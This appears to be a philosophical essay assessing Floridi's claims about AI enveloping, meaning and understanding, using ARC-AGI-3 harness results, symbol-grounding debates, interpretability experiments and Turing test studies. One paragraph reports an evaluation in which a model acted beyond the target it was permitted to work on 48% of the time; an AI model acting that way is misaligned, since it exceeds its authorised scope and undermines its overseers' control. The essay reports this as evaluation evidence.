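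Some harnesses clearly adapt the environment to the machine. ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made, so all of the skill is in the harness. In another trial, researchers developed harnesses using three of the public games. One took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Its human designers had fitted it to certain tasks, and its success did not carry over to tasks it did not fit. This is also a reason for caution about Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, which claims that score for Claude Opus 5 with Strands Agents' own harness. The model's official score is 30.16%, and ARC Prize does not normally verify such claims.

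The harness behind Astra's 99.9% instead preserves the model's earlier work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, describes how the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the official setup. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and once the record passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest moves. The model had to work the game out again at each turn, like the film hero who cannot form new memories. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condensed older material into a summary, its score on the public games almost tripled, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI gains from a higher score, but neither change gives the model any information about a game.

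That makes this harness more like a memory than an envelope. A dishwasher's box changes the task, but this harness left the games unchanged and used the same two features for all of them. Floridi could draw the line between machine and surroundings elsewhere, since he holds that such lines depend on the level of abstraction. But if a model's record of its own thoughts counts as part of the environment, a person's memory should too, and human success at these games would then also be a product of enveloping.

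TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none" in the harness that suits it, but 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard one. The harness certainly mattered more than the effort setting, but it can't account for the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially the same two features and reached only 38.3% on easier games.

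Astra also did some of the adapting itself. In its notes, it reduced each game to a shorthand of objects, coordinates and planned steps. ARC Prize also tested it in a harness where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs for finding routes, for combat and for the guards' patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize rightly treats such results as the joint performance of model and tools, since its human testers had no tools.

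Floridi describes people translating a difficult task into a complex one, but here the machine did the translating. In 2011 he wrote that "it is a sign of intelligence to make stupidity work for you", referring to people who design surroundings for limited machines. By that standard, Astra showed a sign of intelligence. Floridi could answer that Astra was only handling symbols when it wrote its solvers, just as it was when it played. But enveloping was supposed to explain how a machine can succeed without intelligence, and it does not explain how such a machine could build the envelope itself.

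A better reply for Floridi is that the benchmark is already an envelope. The games change only when the player acts, allow only a handful of actions, contain no randomness and have definite goals. Their constitutive rules are as strict as those of chess. ARC Prize itself says that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it does not regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence.

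The reply explains why machines can succeed at such games, but not why the scores rose, because the games were just as tidy in March, when the best systems failed at nearly everything. Astra did not have AlphaZero's advantage of knowing the rules beforehand and practising the same game millions of times, but it may have had a weaker version of it. ARC Prize believes that developers' models had absorbed much of its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it, and warns that a developer could generate many similar games for training. It does not say whether OpenAI did so. If OpenAI did, part of Astra's success would fit Floridi's account fairly well, although the private games were designed to differ from the public ones.

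### Screens, programs and factories

Ordinary computer use is a less clear-cut test. Programmers can give an agent direct access to a program's functions, which is like building the dishwasher's box. Or the agent can look at the screen and click, as a person would, which is closer to TEO at the ironing board, because the buttons and menus were designed for people and nobody has rearranged them for the machine. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2* in this second way, although the game came out after the model's training data ended, but one win is weak evidence. On the launch page *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls that later model the world's best for computer use, but this is the company's own ranking, and the best model could still fail half the time. Benchmarks of everyday computer tasks, such as OSWorld 2.0, provide more direct evidence about Floridi's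 prediction. If scores rise while the programs stay the same, the machines are adapting to the environment, which is the reverse of enveloping.

Moving a large program from one programming language to another is a bigger job, but it tests the prediction less well, because the old program defines what the new one must do and a computer can run both and compare the results. Even if agents did nearly all the work, Floridi could say he would have expected it.

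Agents sometimes also fail in the opposite way to the chess program in the burning building, by acting outside the task they were given. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. So a system may be able to act beyond the boundary its designers intended, where the software is usually machine-friendly too. Floridi says that enveloping has spread from factories to homes, offices and streets. Someone worried about powerful machines could take this spread as a reason for more concern, because it increases what a machine can affect, however little the machine understands.

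The evidence from physical surroundings is closer to what Floridi expected. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. A live line is more demanding than a laboratory, but a car factory is the classic envelope, with known parts arriving in known places, and even there the robot failed about once in 25 attempts. A similar success rate in kitchens the robot had never seen would challenge Floridi's view far more.

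### What would count against it

Floridi's account can accommodate many of these results, perhaps too easily. Software consists of symbols that computers read exactly, so a defender can always say that an agent succeeded at a computer task because the environment was suited to it, and can blame a failure on an incomplete envelope. Alessandro Blasimme, another contributor to the Syndicate symposium, extends the concept to include reforming institutions and ethical norms so that people will trust decisions made with AI. In reply, Floridi says that it may be arbitrary to fix when enveloping began, and wonders whether the wheel or writing should count. If writing counts, all the text a language model has ever processed is part of the envelope, and no success with text could show that the model works outside it.

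A concept that wide also covers people. Drivers depend on roads and signs, and scholars depend on alphabets and libraries, but nobody infers that they are unintelligent. Dependence on a prepared environment is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a lack of intelligence.

The account would be testable if its defenders described the environment before the trial, using features other than the machine's success. They could record whether the machine has the rules in advance, whether a computer can check the outcome, whether objects stay in predictable places and whether anyone has changed the place to suit the machine. If Floridi is right, performance should drop sharply when these features are missing. A driverless bus that ran his village's school route through a winter, with no new signals or markings, would count against his view. So would a robot that ironed as well in strangers' homes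 as in its laboratory, or a World Cup victory by a team of androids, which he dismisses as science fiction.

He could accept any of these as proof of greater capacity, since he already says that more capable machines need less enveloping. But he could no longer explain the machine's success by what people had done to its surroundings.

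## Producing text without understanding it

Enveloping may explain how a machine that understands nothing can succeed, but it gives no reason to believe that the machine understands nothing. For that, Floridi relies on an argument about form and meaning. Language models, Floridi wrote in 2023, do "statistically" what people do "semantically", because they work on the formal structure of a text and not on what it means. The argument has three premises:

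1. A computer handles symbols only by their form.
2. The meaning of a text is something other than its form, and the form alone does not supply it.
3. Understanding a text means grasping its meaning.

It follows that no amount of processing alone will let a computer understand a text. Floridi compares the supposed growth of machine intelligence to adding zeros, which gives zero however many there are.

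Few people dispute that each step of a program depends only on the form of the symbols. The disagreement is about whether a huge number of such steps, organised in the right way, could amount to understanding meaning, and about what meaning is.

### The Chinese room and the blank side of the jigsaw

John Searle gave the best-known defence of this argument in 1980. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes back the ones it prescribes. The rules are so good that the people outside think a native speaker wrote the answers. Searle doesn't understand a word of the exchange, yet he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program. He concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, however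 good the results.

According to the "systems reply", the whole system of man, rulebook and characters might understand Chinese even if Searle, who is only one component of it, like the processor in a computer, does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. But the memorised rules might run as a second system in his head that understands Chinese even though he doesn't, so his own ignorance doesn't settle whether the system understands it. The thought experiment also relies on intuitions about a man with a book. Doing GPT-3's arithmetic by hand for one short summary would take far longer than a lifetime, and intuitions about work on that scale are unreliable, whichever side they favour.

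Floridi sides with Searle. In an interview after ChatGPT appeared, he said that Searle's critics had missed the essential point that syntactic engines don't process semantics. But defenders of the systems reply dispute that very claim for the system as a whole, so restating it doesn't answer them.

In the same interview he offered his own analogy, a 5,000-piece jigsaw of Copacabana. A person assembling it looks at the colours and reasons that a blue piece must belong to the sea or the sky. An AI system turns all the pieces face down and fits them together by shape alone. Onlookers see the finished puzzle and conclude that the machine understood the picture, because they could not have completed it any other way themselves.

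The jigsaw, like the mowed lawn, shows that different processes can give the same result, but it is a weaker analogy for language. A manufacturer cuts the pieces without regard to what is printed on them, so somebody who assembles the puzzle face down learns nothing about Copacabana. But people write "umbrella" near "rain" because of how umbrellas and rain are connected, and they would write differently if the world were different. To resemble language, the puzzle would need pieces whose shapes depended on the picture, so that all the sky pieces had long tabs, for example. Someone who assembled that puzzle face down would learn a good deal about how the picture is arranged, though perhaps not that it shows a beach.

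### Floridi's agreement with Searle

Floridi's support for Searle seems inconsistent with his mockery of the AItheists, who start from the same claim about syntactic engines. In his 2022 article, Floridi lists an article by Searle among the "old-fashioned publications" about what computers can't do, but in the interview he says that Searle was and is right. An AItheist could also agree with what Floridi grants in the 2022 article, that present machines have the intelligence of an abacus, which is zero, and that nobody seems able to explain how a conscious, intelligent being might emerge from a Turing machine.

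On the most charitable reading, Floridi agrees with the AItheists that computers lack understanding and rejects only their inferences that AI causes no problems and that certain tasks must be beyond computers. Machine translation is his example of such a task. A program can translate well enough to change translators' work without understanding any of the sentences. Floridi can therefore consistently hold that Searle is right about the process and that the AItheists are wrong about the results and the consequences.

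Floridi endorses Turing's remark that the question whether machines can think is too meaningless to discuss, yet in the same part of the article he says that computers outdo people "without thinking". To reconcile the two, he would have to add that the question is meaningless only until someone defines "think". Searle's argument also goes further than Floridi's position. If it works, it applies to every possible program, whereas Floridi calls true AI logically possible but utterly implausible. Someone who accepts the Chinese room argument should say, as Searle did, that no program could be enough and that a thinking machine would need something besides its program.

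### Parrots and lazy students

In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrots", which popularised the view that language models write without understanding. "Stochastic" means involving chance. Floridi thinks the comparison helps "only partially". He considers it unfair to parrots, which are more intelligent than any AI, and he argues that it suggests repetition, while language models restructure what they have absorbed and synthesise new texts.

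He prefers to compare them with mediocre or lazy students, many of whose essays he marked at Oxford. Given a dozen references, such a student takes a little from each and produces a coherent essay "without having understood much or added anything". His favourite image comes from Alessandro Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*, in which a conjuror stuffs his mouth with tow, a coarse fibre, and pulls out endless ribbon while a gullible onlooker gapes.

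The difference between Floridi's view and the parrot comparison affects what counts as evidence. A single original limerick would refute the claim that models only repeat, but not Floridi's view, because he expects that kind of originality. Bender and her co-authors used "parrot" to describe a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. This is quite close to what Floridi says, and not really a claim about repetition either.

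The comparison with a lazy student is awkward for the claim that models understand nothing. The student can read the references, so he has understood something, even if not much. If models are like him, they also understand a little, and the claim is wrong. If they understand nothing, their essays may resemble his, but they don't produce them the way he does.

### The symbol grounding problem

Floridi holds that readers supply the meaning of a model's text. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, not only for people who read its output. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese couldn't learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese, because every definition would lead to more unknown characters. To learn what the words mean, they would need some of the symbols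 to be connected to something that isn't a symbol.

In 2005, Taddeo and Floridi reviewed fifteen years of proposed solutions to the symbol grounding problem and set a strict condition for success, which they called zero semantical commitment. The system may not start with built-in meanings or be given them from outside, but it may use other resources, such as computation or perception. They judged that none of the proposals met the condition, because each implicitly relied on meanings that were built in or supplied from outside. Two years later they offered their own solution, in which an artificial agent's first symbols get their meaning from the actions it performs.

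A language model clearly fails the 2005 condition, since it learns from text to which people have already given meaning. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that models therefore "circumvent" the grounding problem rather than solve it. People ground their words by perceiving things, handling them, and belonging to a community in which others can ask them to justify what they say. Someone who writes that snow is white has usually seen snow. A model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, which isn't the same as learning that Paris is the capital of France. It learns the patterns that people's dealings with the world have produced in their language, but on this view it has no access to the world apart from that language.

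The three authors put this into mathematics by comparing two routes from a question to a set of propositions. On the human route, an ideally well-informed person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the machine route, a user writes a prompt, the model produces a string of words, and the user interprets the string. The machine route succeeds when

propositions from the model ⊆ propositions from the human route

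The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. If someone asks for the main inputs of photosynthesis, the human route gives light, carbon dioxide and water. A model's answer of "light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but sound. If the model adds "soil", it produces a proposition outside the human set, which the authors define as a hallucination. A refusal always counts as sound because it asserts nothing. A customer-service chatbot that gives correct programming advice counts as a failure because nothing in its company's documents supports the advice.

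This single definition covers several kinds of error, but it measures whether the available texts support an answer, not whether the answer is true. A correct guess about the cause of a disease would count as a hallucination if no existing text supported it. The mathematics also doesn't show that models lack grounding, because the human route in the comparison runs through text too. The authors draw an arrow for a person's direct experience of the world, but it plays no part in the test of success, and they say its role is mainly conceptual.

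They also claim that hallucinations are built into the design of language models and that nobody can eradicate them. That doesn't follow from the definition either, since a model that refused every question would never hallucinate. Their better point is that a model without access to the world has no independent way to check whether a plausible sentence is true. Experiments are needed to find out how often such a model goes wrong.

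Floridi and colleagues argue that a camera or a robot body only gives a system richer content, because images are representations that people have made with devices, and a robot's sensors deliver more data for it to process. But an eye also turns light into signals, and a brain has nothing else to work on. If processing signals from a sensor rules out contact with the world, it seems to rule out human contact too. They answer that human contact is "experiential", while the robot's is merely "representational". The argument then depends on consciousness and no longer on the difference between form and meaning.

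It is also stricter than Taddeo and Floridi's 2007 proposal that an artificial agent of the right design could ground its symbols by acting. The 2025 paper leaves some room for this, since it says that whether much better sensing and movement could ever suffice is contentious. Its firm conclusion covers current systems, and its formal analysis covers only a single exchange with a model that has finished training.

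### Meaning as role, commitment or causal link

Some theories of meaning make it easier to credit language models with understanding. According to conceptual role semantics, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. To have the concept of buying, for example, is to connect it in the right ways with selling, owning, paying and owing. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models capture important aspects of meaning in this sense, because the models' internal states are related to one another in many of the same ways.

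Floridi and colleagues accept that the relations exist but deny that they amount to the kind of meaning found in human thought, because people's concepts get their roles partly from perception and social practice. This reply won't persuade a defender of the theory, who doubts that meaning requires either. It also weakens the claim from models having no meaning to their lacking the human kind, which is much easier to defend.

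Another theory ties meaning to rules of use. Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that training with human feedback brings models under the norms of a language, so the grounding problem doesn't arise for them. Floridi and his co-authors answer with the philosopher Robert Brandom's version of the theory. In this version, someone who makes a claim commits to it, must be ready to give reasons for it, and is responsible if it proves false. They argue that training adjusts a model's parameters after a bad score, but the model can't consider whether the criticism was fair, and nobody can hold it responsible. They conclude that people use models within the practice of giving reasons, but models don't take part in it.

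The critics' most convincing reply is that a chatbot takes no responsibility for what it says. It can list reasons for almost anything it has written, but it has nothing at stake in them and may well give up a correct claim when the user objects. This establishes a lack of responsibility, but not that the chatbot means nothing by what it says. Young children also bear little responsibility for what they say, and few people would conclude that they mean nothing by it.

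On other theories, which appeal to causes and functions, an internal state is about Paris if it carries information about Paris and has the function of doing so. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply this idea in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), whose title refers to the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. They argue that the problem is solvable for language models, and that having a body or other senses is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving it. As Floridi and colleagues describe the argument, training with human feedback can give a model's internal states a function that involves the world, because people reward answers that describe the world correctly. In some limited domains, training on text alone might be enough.

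The reply is that any such link is derivative, since it runs through texts by people who had links of their own. A historian's link to Julius Caesar is derivative in the same way. Floridi and his co-authors allow that a reader can learn about Paris from reliable documents without going there, so an indirect link can be a real one. They could still insist that the historian understands the documents only because she has some first-hand experience of rulers, knives and betrayals. The disagreement would then be about whether a system needs some direct contact before indirect contact can count as a real link.

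Abstract words make that harder to settle. The philosopher Guy Dove, whom the 2025 paper discusses, argues that human knowledge of meanings is only partly grounded in the senses and depends partly on language alone. He agrees with Floridi that this knowledge rests on a bodily foundation that models lack. But if much of what people know about inflation comes from language, the difference between a person and a model is smaller for "inflation" than for "grasp" or "cold".

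Developers now also train models on programs that either pass or fail a test, and the result depends on what the computer did, not on what anyone wrote about it. Floridi and his co-authors treat tool output as more content for the model to consult. That description suits a search engine, but it suits a failed program less well, because the failure is an event that the model's own output caused.

### Explanations and reasoning

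In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) apply the contrast between statistics and meaning to abduction, which is inference from an effect to a possible cause. For example, someone who comes home to a wet lawn supposes that it has rained. A more careful reasoner also considers the sprinkler and accepts whichever explanation best accounts for all the evidence.

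A language model asked why a car won't start on a cold morning may suggest a weak battery, then thick engine oil, and settle on the battery. According to these authors, the model was trained on many explanations of this form and produces a probable one, including the verdict, so its output looks like a mechanic weighing hypotheses. They call this a stochastic core with an abductive appearance. Such a model can propose hypotheses, sometimes ones that a person had missed, but it doesn't test them. It also tends to offer an explanation when it should say that it doesn't know. The authors advise readers to treat its answers like the opinion of an anonymous forum poster.

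They consider the objection that models sometimes beat people at reasoning tasks. They reply that a model may have learned the template from many similar problems, like a student who has seen the worked examples, and may fail when the format changes. Their claim is testable because a model that did as well on altered problems as on familiar ones would count against it.

Other replies concede less. One is that GPT-5.1, OpenAI's model of late 2025, still works by predicting the next token, even when it writes hidden reasoning before it answers. That is true, but a person doing long division on paper also writes one digit after another. The question is whether the earlier steps determine the later ones in the right way. Another reply is that building an "abduction engine" into a future model would only reinforce the critique, because it would show that the model had needed one. By that reasoning,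 both a model's failure and its repair count as support for the critique.

They also write that nothing extraordinary sets each new GPT model apart from the last except scale and broader data. But in 2023 Floridi attributed ChatGPT's leap over GPT-3 to reinforcement learning. The 2023 statement is better, and the difference matters here because reinforcement learning can reward a model for reaching a correct conclusion, not just for sounding like people who reached one.

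More recent evidence gives the authors some support. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey that also tested a range of open and closed models on standard benchmarks, concludes that abductive reasoning in language models "remains at an early stage". But this finding is about how well models reason abductively, so it fits poorly with the view that they don't do it at all. The survey also suggests using reinforcement learning to make models favour explanations that are coherent, simple and robust to new evidence.

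### Evidence from inside the models

Critics of Floridi and Chiriatti's verdict on GPT-3 doubt that "statistical" and "semantic" are opposites. At every step GPT-3 chooses among 50,257 pieces of text, so after 18 steps there are more possible passages than atoms in the universe. No network could store a separate probability for each passage, so it has to compress by finding and storing regularities. These include rules of grammar, but also the relations between a word and its translation, or between an instruction and a text that follows it. The critics conclude that GPT-3 could handle many tasks that involve meaning, but not the task of telling the truth. Its training rewarded whatever was plausible in context, even if it was false, such as a talking wolf in a fairy tale.

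The argument makes it likely that a model holds more than surface patterns, but researchers can also look. The study of what happens inside a trained network goes by the name of interpretability. Floridi and colleagues discuss an experiment of this kind by Shuyu Wu and colleagues (2025), who kept words or images that describe a scene apart from the words that somebody says about it. They then measured surprisal, which is how unexpected the model finds the next word:

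surprisal = −log(probability of the word)

A matching scene lowered the surprisal of the corresponding word by more than the tendency of scene and word to appear together would predict. Wu and colleagues traced the effect to certain attention heads, components that carry information from one place in the input to another. Heads in the middle layers moved information from the scene to the position where the model predicts the word. When the researchers disabled some of them, surprisal rose and performance fell.

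In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on a two-step question. They asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The sentence doesn't mention Texas, but the researchers found that internal features for Texas became active after the model read "Dallas" and before it answered "Austin". When they suppressed those features and substituted the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the model may not always work this neatly.

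Interventions like these are better evidence than finding that a network contains some information. A thermometer in a drawer contains information about the temperature but has no effect on the heating. Changing the features for Texas changed the answer in the way one would expect if they stood for the state. This counts against the claim by Floridi and colleagues, in the 2025 paper on reasoning, that models have no explicit representations of meaning. It also counts against explaining the answer as the most common ending of a familiar sentence, at least in this case.

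Floridi's reply to Wu's experiment would apply to Lindsey's too. He and his co-authors call the mechanism a "more complex and layered form of circumvention", because the scene reaches the model as data and the model maps one set of representations onto another. Neither experiment refutes this. The features for Texas connect Dallas with Austin, and a person who had only read about Texas might connect them in the same way, but the experiment can't show whether Texas means anything to the model.

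A defender of conceptual role semantics would count the same features as a small piece of meaning, because on that theory their connections give them meaning. Both sides can predict the result with the California features. To predict different results, they would have to name something that a system with genuine understanding could do and a system with well-organised representations could not. Floridi and his co-authors come closest to this when they say that models fail on cases that the patterns in their training text don't cover.

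## The tests set for language models and later results

In 2020, a few months after GPT-3 was released, Floridi and Chiriatti looked for questions whose answers would reveal that a system lacked understanding. They reported three tests, in mathematics, semantics and ethics, and thought GPT-3 did badly on all of them.

### Reversible questions

Floridi and Chiriatti call a question irreversible when its answer doesn't show whether a person or a machine gave it. For example, the answer "Paris" doesn't show which of them named the capital of France. They take the term from computing. A NOT gate is reversible because its input can be worked out from its output. An XOR gate is irreversible because it outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and that output doesn't show which input it was. They count sums, factual questions and yes-or-no questions as irreversible, even when the answer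 is wrong.

A question is reversible if its answer lets someone infer whether a human or a machine gave it. Floridi and Chiriatti suggest that "semantic" questions, such as what sorts of things one can do with a shoe, may be reversible because answering them takes understanding and perhaps experience. They limit this claim with the phrase "at least until now", a qualification they call essential.

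Answers seldom allow an inference with complete certainty, so reversibility is better treated as a matter of degree. Suppose the questioner starts out thinking a human and a machine equally likely. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(human | answer) = P(answer | human) ÷ [P(answer | human) + P(answer | machine)]

where P(answer | human) is the probability that a person would give that answer. If people and machines are equally likely to say "Paris", the result stays at one half and the questioner has learned nothing. If 90% of people but only 10% of machines would give a certain answer, hearing it raises the probability of a human to 90%.

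By this measure, a question is reversible whenever people and machines give a particular answer to it at different rates. A wrong sum can reveal a machine if people rarely make that mistake, and so can a correct answer to a trivia question that almost nobody could answer. Even yes-or-no questions can be informative. When Salvador Dalí appeared on the television quiz *What's My Line?* in 1957, he said yes so often that a panellist asked whether he was a human being. No question is permanently reversible or irreversible, which fits the phrase "at least until now". But the measure conflicts with the claim that sums and facts can't give a machine away.

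### What GPT-3 and ChatGPT answered

For the mathematical test, Floridi and Chiriatti asked GPT-3 to solve x + 4 = 10, and it correctly gave 6. They then asked it to solve x + 40000 = 100000, and it gave 50000 instead of 60000. They advised anyone tempted to do mathematics with GPT-3 to use the free app on their phone instead.

For their semantic test, which they also call the Turing test, Floridi and Chiriatti asked GPT-3 how many feet fit in a shoe. GPT-3 continued with a conversation in which a man tells a boy that the answer is ten, and then that there are ten inches in a yard. They attribute this to GPT-3's "having no understanding of the semantics and contexts of the request".

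For the ethical test, they asked GPT-3 what it thought about black people. Its continuation described a man who said he had no problem with them but didn't want to be around them, and who admitted using racist slurs. The two authors add that GPT-3 regularly endorsed stereotypes in further trials, which they don't show, and joke sadly that it had passed the "racist Turing Test". This test differs from the other two because people who understand a question also give racist answers. A racist answer is evidence of what was in the training text, but it doesn't show that a machine lacks understanding.

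After describing the tests, they conclude that GPT-3 is as intelligent and conscious as an old typewriter.

In 2023 Floridi asked ChatGPT a new question: what is the name of Laura's mother's only daughter? The answer has to be Laura, whose name is in the question. He called the reply "kindly idiotic" and took it to show the limits of a mechanism that understands nothing of the text it processes. But he wrote that the answer "was" idiotic rather than "is", because developers tend to fix such errors once they are known. The original question is therefore a poor test of later models, whose training data may include it. A fairer test would change the names and the family relationship.

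### Blunt's criticism

In *Imitating Imitation* (2021), the philosopher C. J. Blunt argues that the three tests don't support the conclusions. Floridi and Chiriatti show a single output for each prompt and don't say whether it was typical, the best or the worst. They also don't give the settings, the most important of which is temperature. Temperature controls how often the model picks a less probable continuation. At temperature zero GPT-3 always picks the most probable one, and at high temperatures it is much more likely to produce nonsense.

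The prompt about the shoe also began without a capital letter and ended with a closing quotation mark that nothing had opened. GPT-3 was built to continue a text, not to answer a questioner, and on the web a closing quotation mark usually comes in the middle of a story or a news report, so it wrote a story. Blunt finds the boy's conversation rather witty, since both "feet" and "yard" have a second meaning. The ethical prompt had the same stray quotation mark, and GPT-3 continued it with what reads like a police or newspaper interview. Reporting a racist's opinions is different from expressing a racist opinion, though Blunt agrees that language models can produce plenty of racist opinions.

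Without access to GPT-3, Blunt repeated the prompts on its smaller predecessor, GPT-2. When the prompt included the quotation mark, GPT-2 also produced dialogue. When Blunt labelled the prompt as a question and left a space for the answer, GPT-2 produced "One" and attributed it to the journalist H. L. Mencken. A few outputs from a different model can't establish what GPT-3 would have done, but they make the effect of punctuation plausible.

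A correct answer to a test question doesn't prove understanding, because a system can produce one by copying a pattern. Blunt gave GPT-2 two silly questions that both had the answer "one", then asked how many feet fit in a shoe. GPT-2 answered "one" again, and went on to say that a day has one hour. The correct answer to the shoe question is also unclear, because Blunt's cat can fit all four feet into a shoe.

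Blunt doesn't claim that GPT-3 could have passed for a person. In 2020 the blogger Kevin Lacker asked it how many bonks are in a quoit, and it answered three. When he asked who won the 2023 World Series, it named the New York Yankees. But when the prompt included examples of replies such as "I don't know" or "that doesn't make sense", it often used them appropriately. So some of its invented facts came from a format in which every question had an answer.

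### From sums to research mathematics

Blunt objects that the mathematical test picked out a weakness OpenAI had already measured. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports 80.2% accuracy on three-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction. The researchers searched the training data for the test problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, so GPT-3 must have computed most of its correct answers somehow rather than retrieved them from that data. Blunt adds that a model with 13 billion parameters got only about 10% of three-digit problems right, so the ability appeared quite suddenly as the models grew.

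These figures flatter GPT-3 a little, because OpenAI's researchers had put solved examples in the prompt and Floridi and Chiriatti had not. *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) sets out the results for both conditions, rounded here to whole percentages:

| Digits | Addition, no examples | Addition, with examples | Subtraction, no examples | Subtraction, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 100% | 58% | 99% |
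| 3 | 34% | 80% | 48% | 94% |
| 4 | 4% | 26% | 8% | 27% |
| 5 | 1% | 9% | 1% | 10% |

The model was almost certain to fail when given five-digit numbers and no examples. The output that Floridi and Chiriatti printed was therefore typical, although they could not have known this from one attempt.

Other evidence supports their suspicion that GPT-3 was recalling patterns, at least with large numbers. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 correctly added 12345678 and 87654321 to get 99999999, but gave the same answer when the researchers removed the last digit from the second number. They guessed that it had seen the first sum online and could not calculate at all, though the latter claim is too strong given the three-digit results. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, attributes part of the trouble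 to the way long numbers are split at unpredictable places into the pieces of text that a model reads, which makes it hard to line up the digits. It also reports that accuracy was higher for numbers that appeared more often in ordinary text, as one would expect of a system that partly calculates and partly remembers.

Leading models are no longer tested on five-digit sums. In July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 50 research-level problems, and the best system solved about 5% of them. Epoch later found errors in many FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this version in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. It then solved the last remaining problem, which no AI system had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two percentages come from different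 versions of the test, but the corrections alone could hardly explain so large a gap.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians will have to check them. Language models can still produce false answers, as earlier ones did, but the errors can now be harder to detect. Anybody could see that GPT-3 was guessing when it invented a World Series winner, whereas an expert may need weeks to find a false step in a long proof.

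Floridi and Chiriatti could accept all of this. They had classed mathematical questions as irreversible, so on their own account a correct answer never indicated understanding. But by the same reasoning, the wrong answer of 50000 wasn't evidence of a lack of understanding, and it shouldn't have counted as support for the comparison with a typewriter.

### The Turing test

Turing's imitation game was supposed to be a harder test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. In 1950 Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Floridi and Chiriatti treat this as a prediction that computers would pass by then. But *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 70% was only a forecast. Turing's criterion was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often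 with a machine as with a man pretending to be a woman.

Floridi was right that no program would win the Loebner gold medal by the deadline of his aubergine bet, so he never had to eat the aubergine. He had taken the deadline from Eric Schmidt of Google, who said in July 2013 that many people in AI expected a computer to pass the Turing test within five years. Floridi had also been a judge in 2014, when some people claimed that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed. He blamed the other judges for asking questions such as "do you like ice-cream", which a machine could answer by tossing a coin.

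In 2022 Floridi called the Turing test a very low bar that no AI had ever cleared, and said that programs kept failing it in the same way, using tricks from the 1960s. He had earlier qualified his assessment with "at least until now", but this time he described the state of AI "today and for any realistically foreseeable future".

Three years later, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first robust evidence of a machine passing the standard version of the test. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The study included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s,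 to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

Some models received a persona, a set of instructions to behave like a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words. The others were told only to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with some background about the game and the news. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human:

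| System | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators who compared GPT-4.5 in its persona with a real person were wrong nearly three times out of four, whereas random guessing would be wrong half the time. Even without the persona, they identified GPT-4.5 correctly 64% of the time, below the 70% in Turing's forecast.

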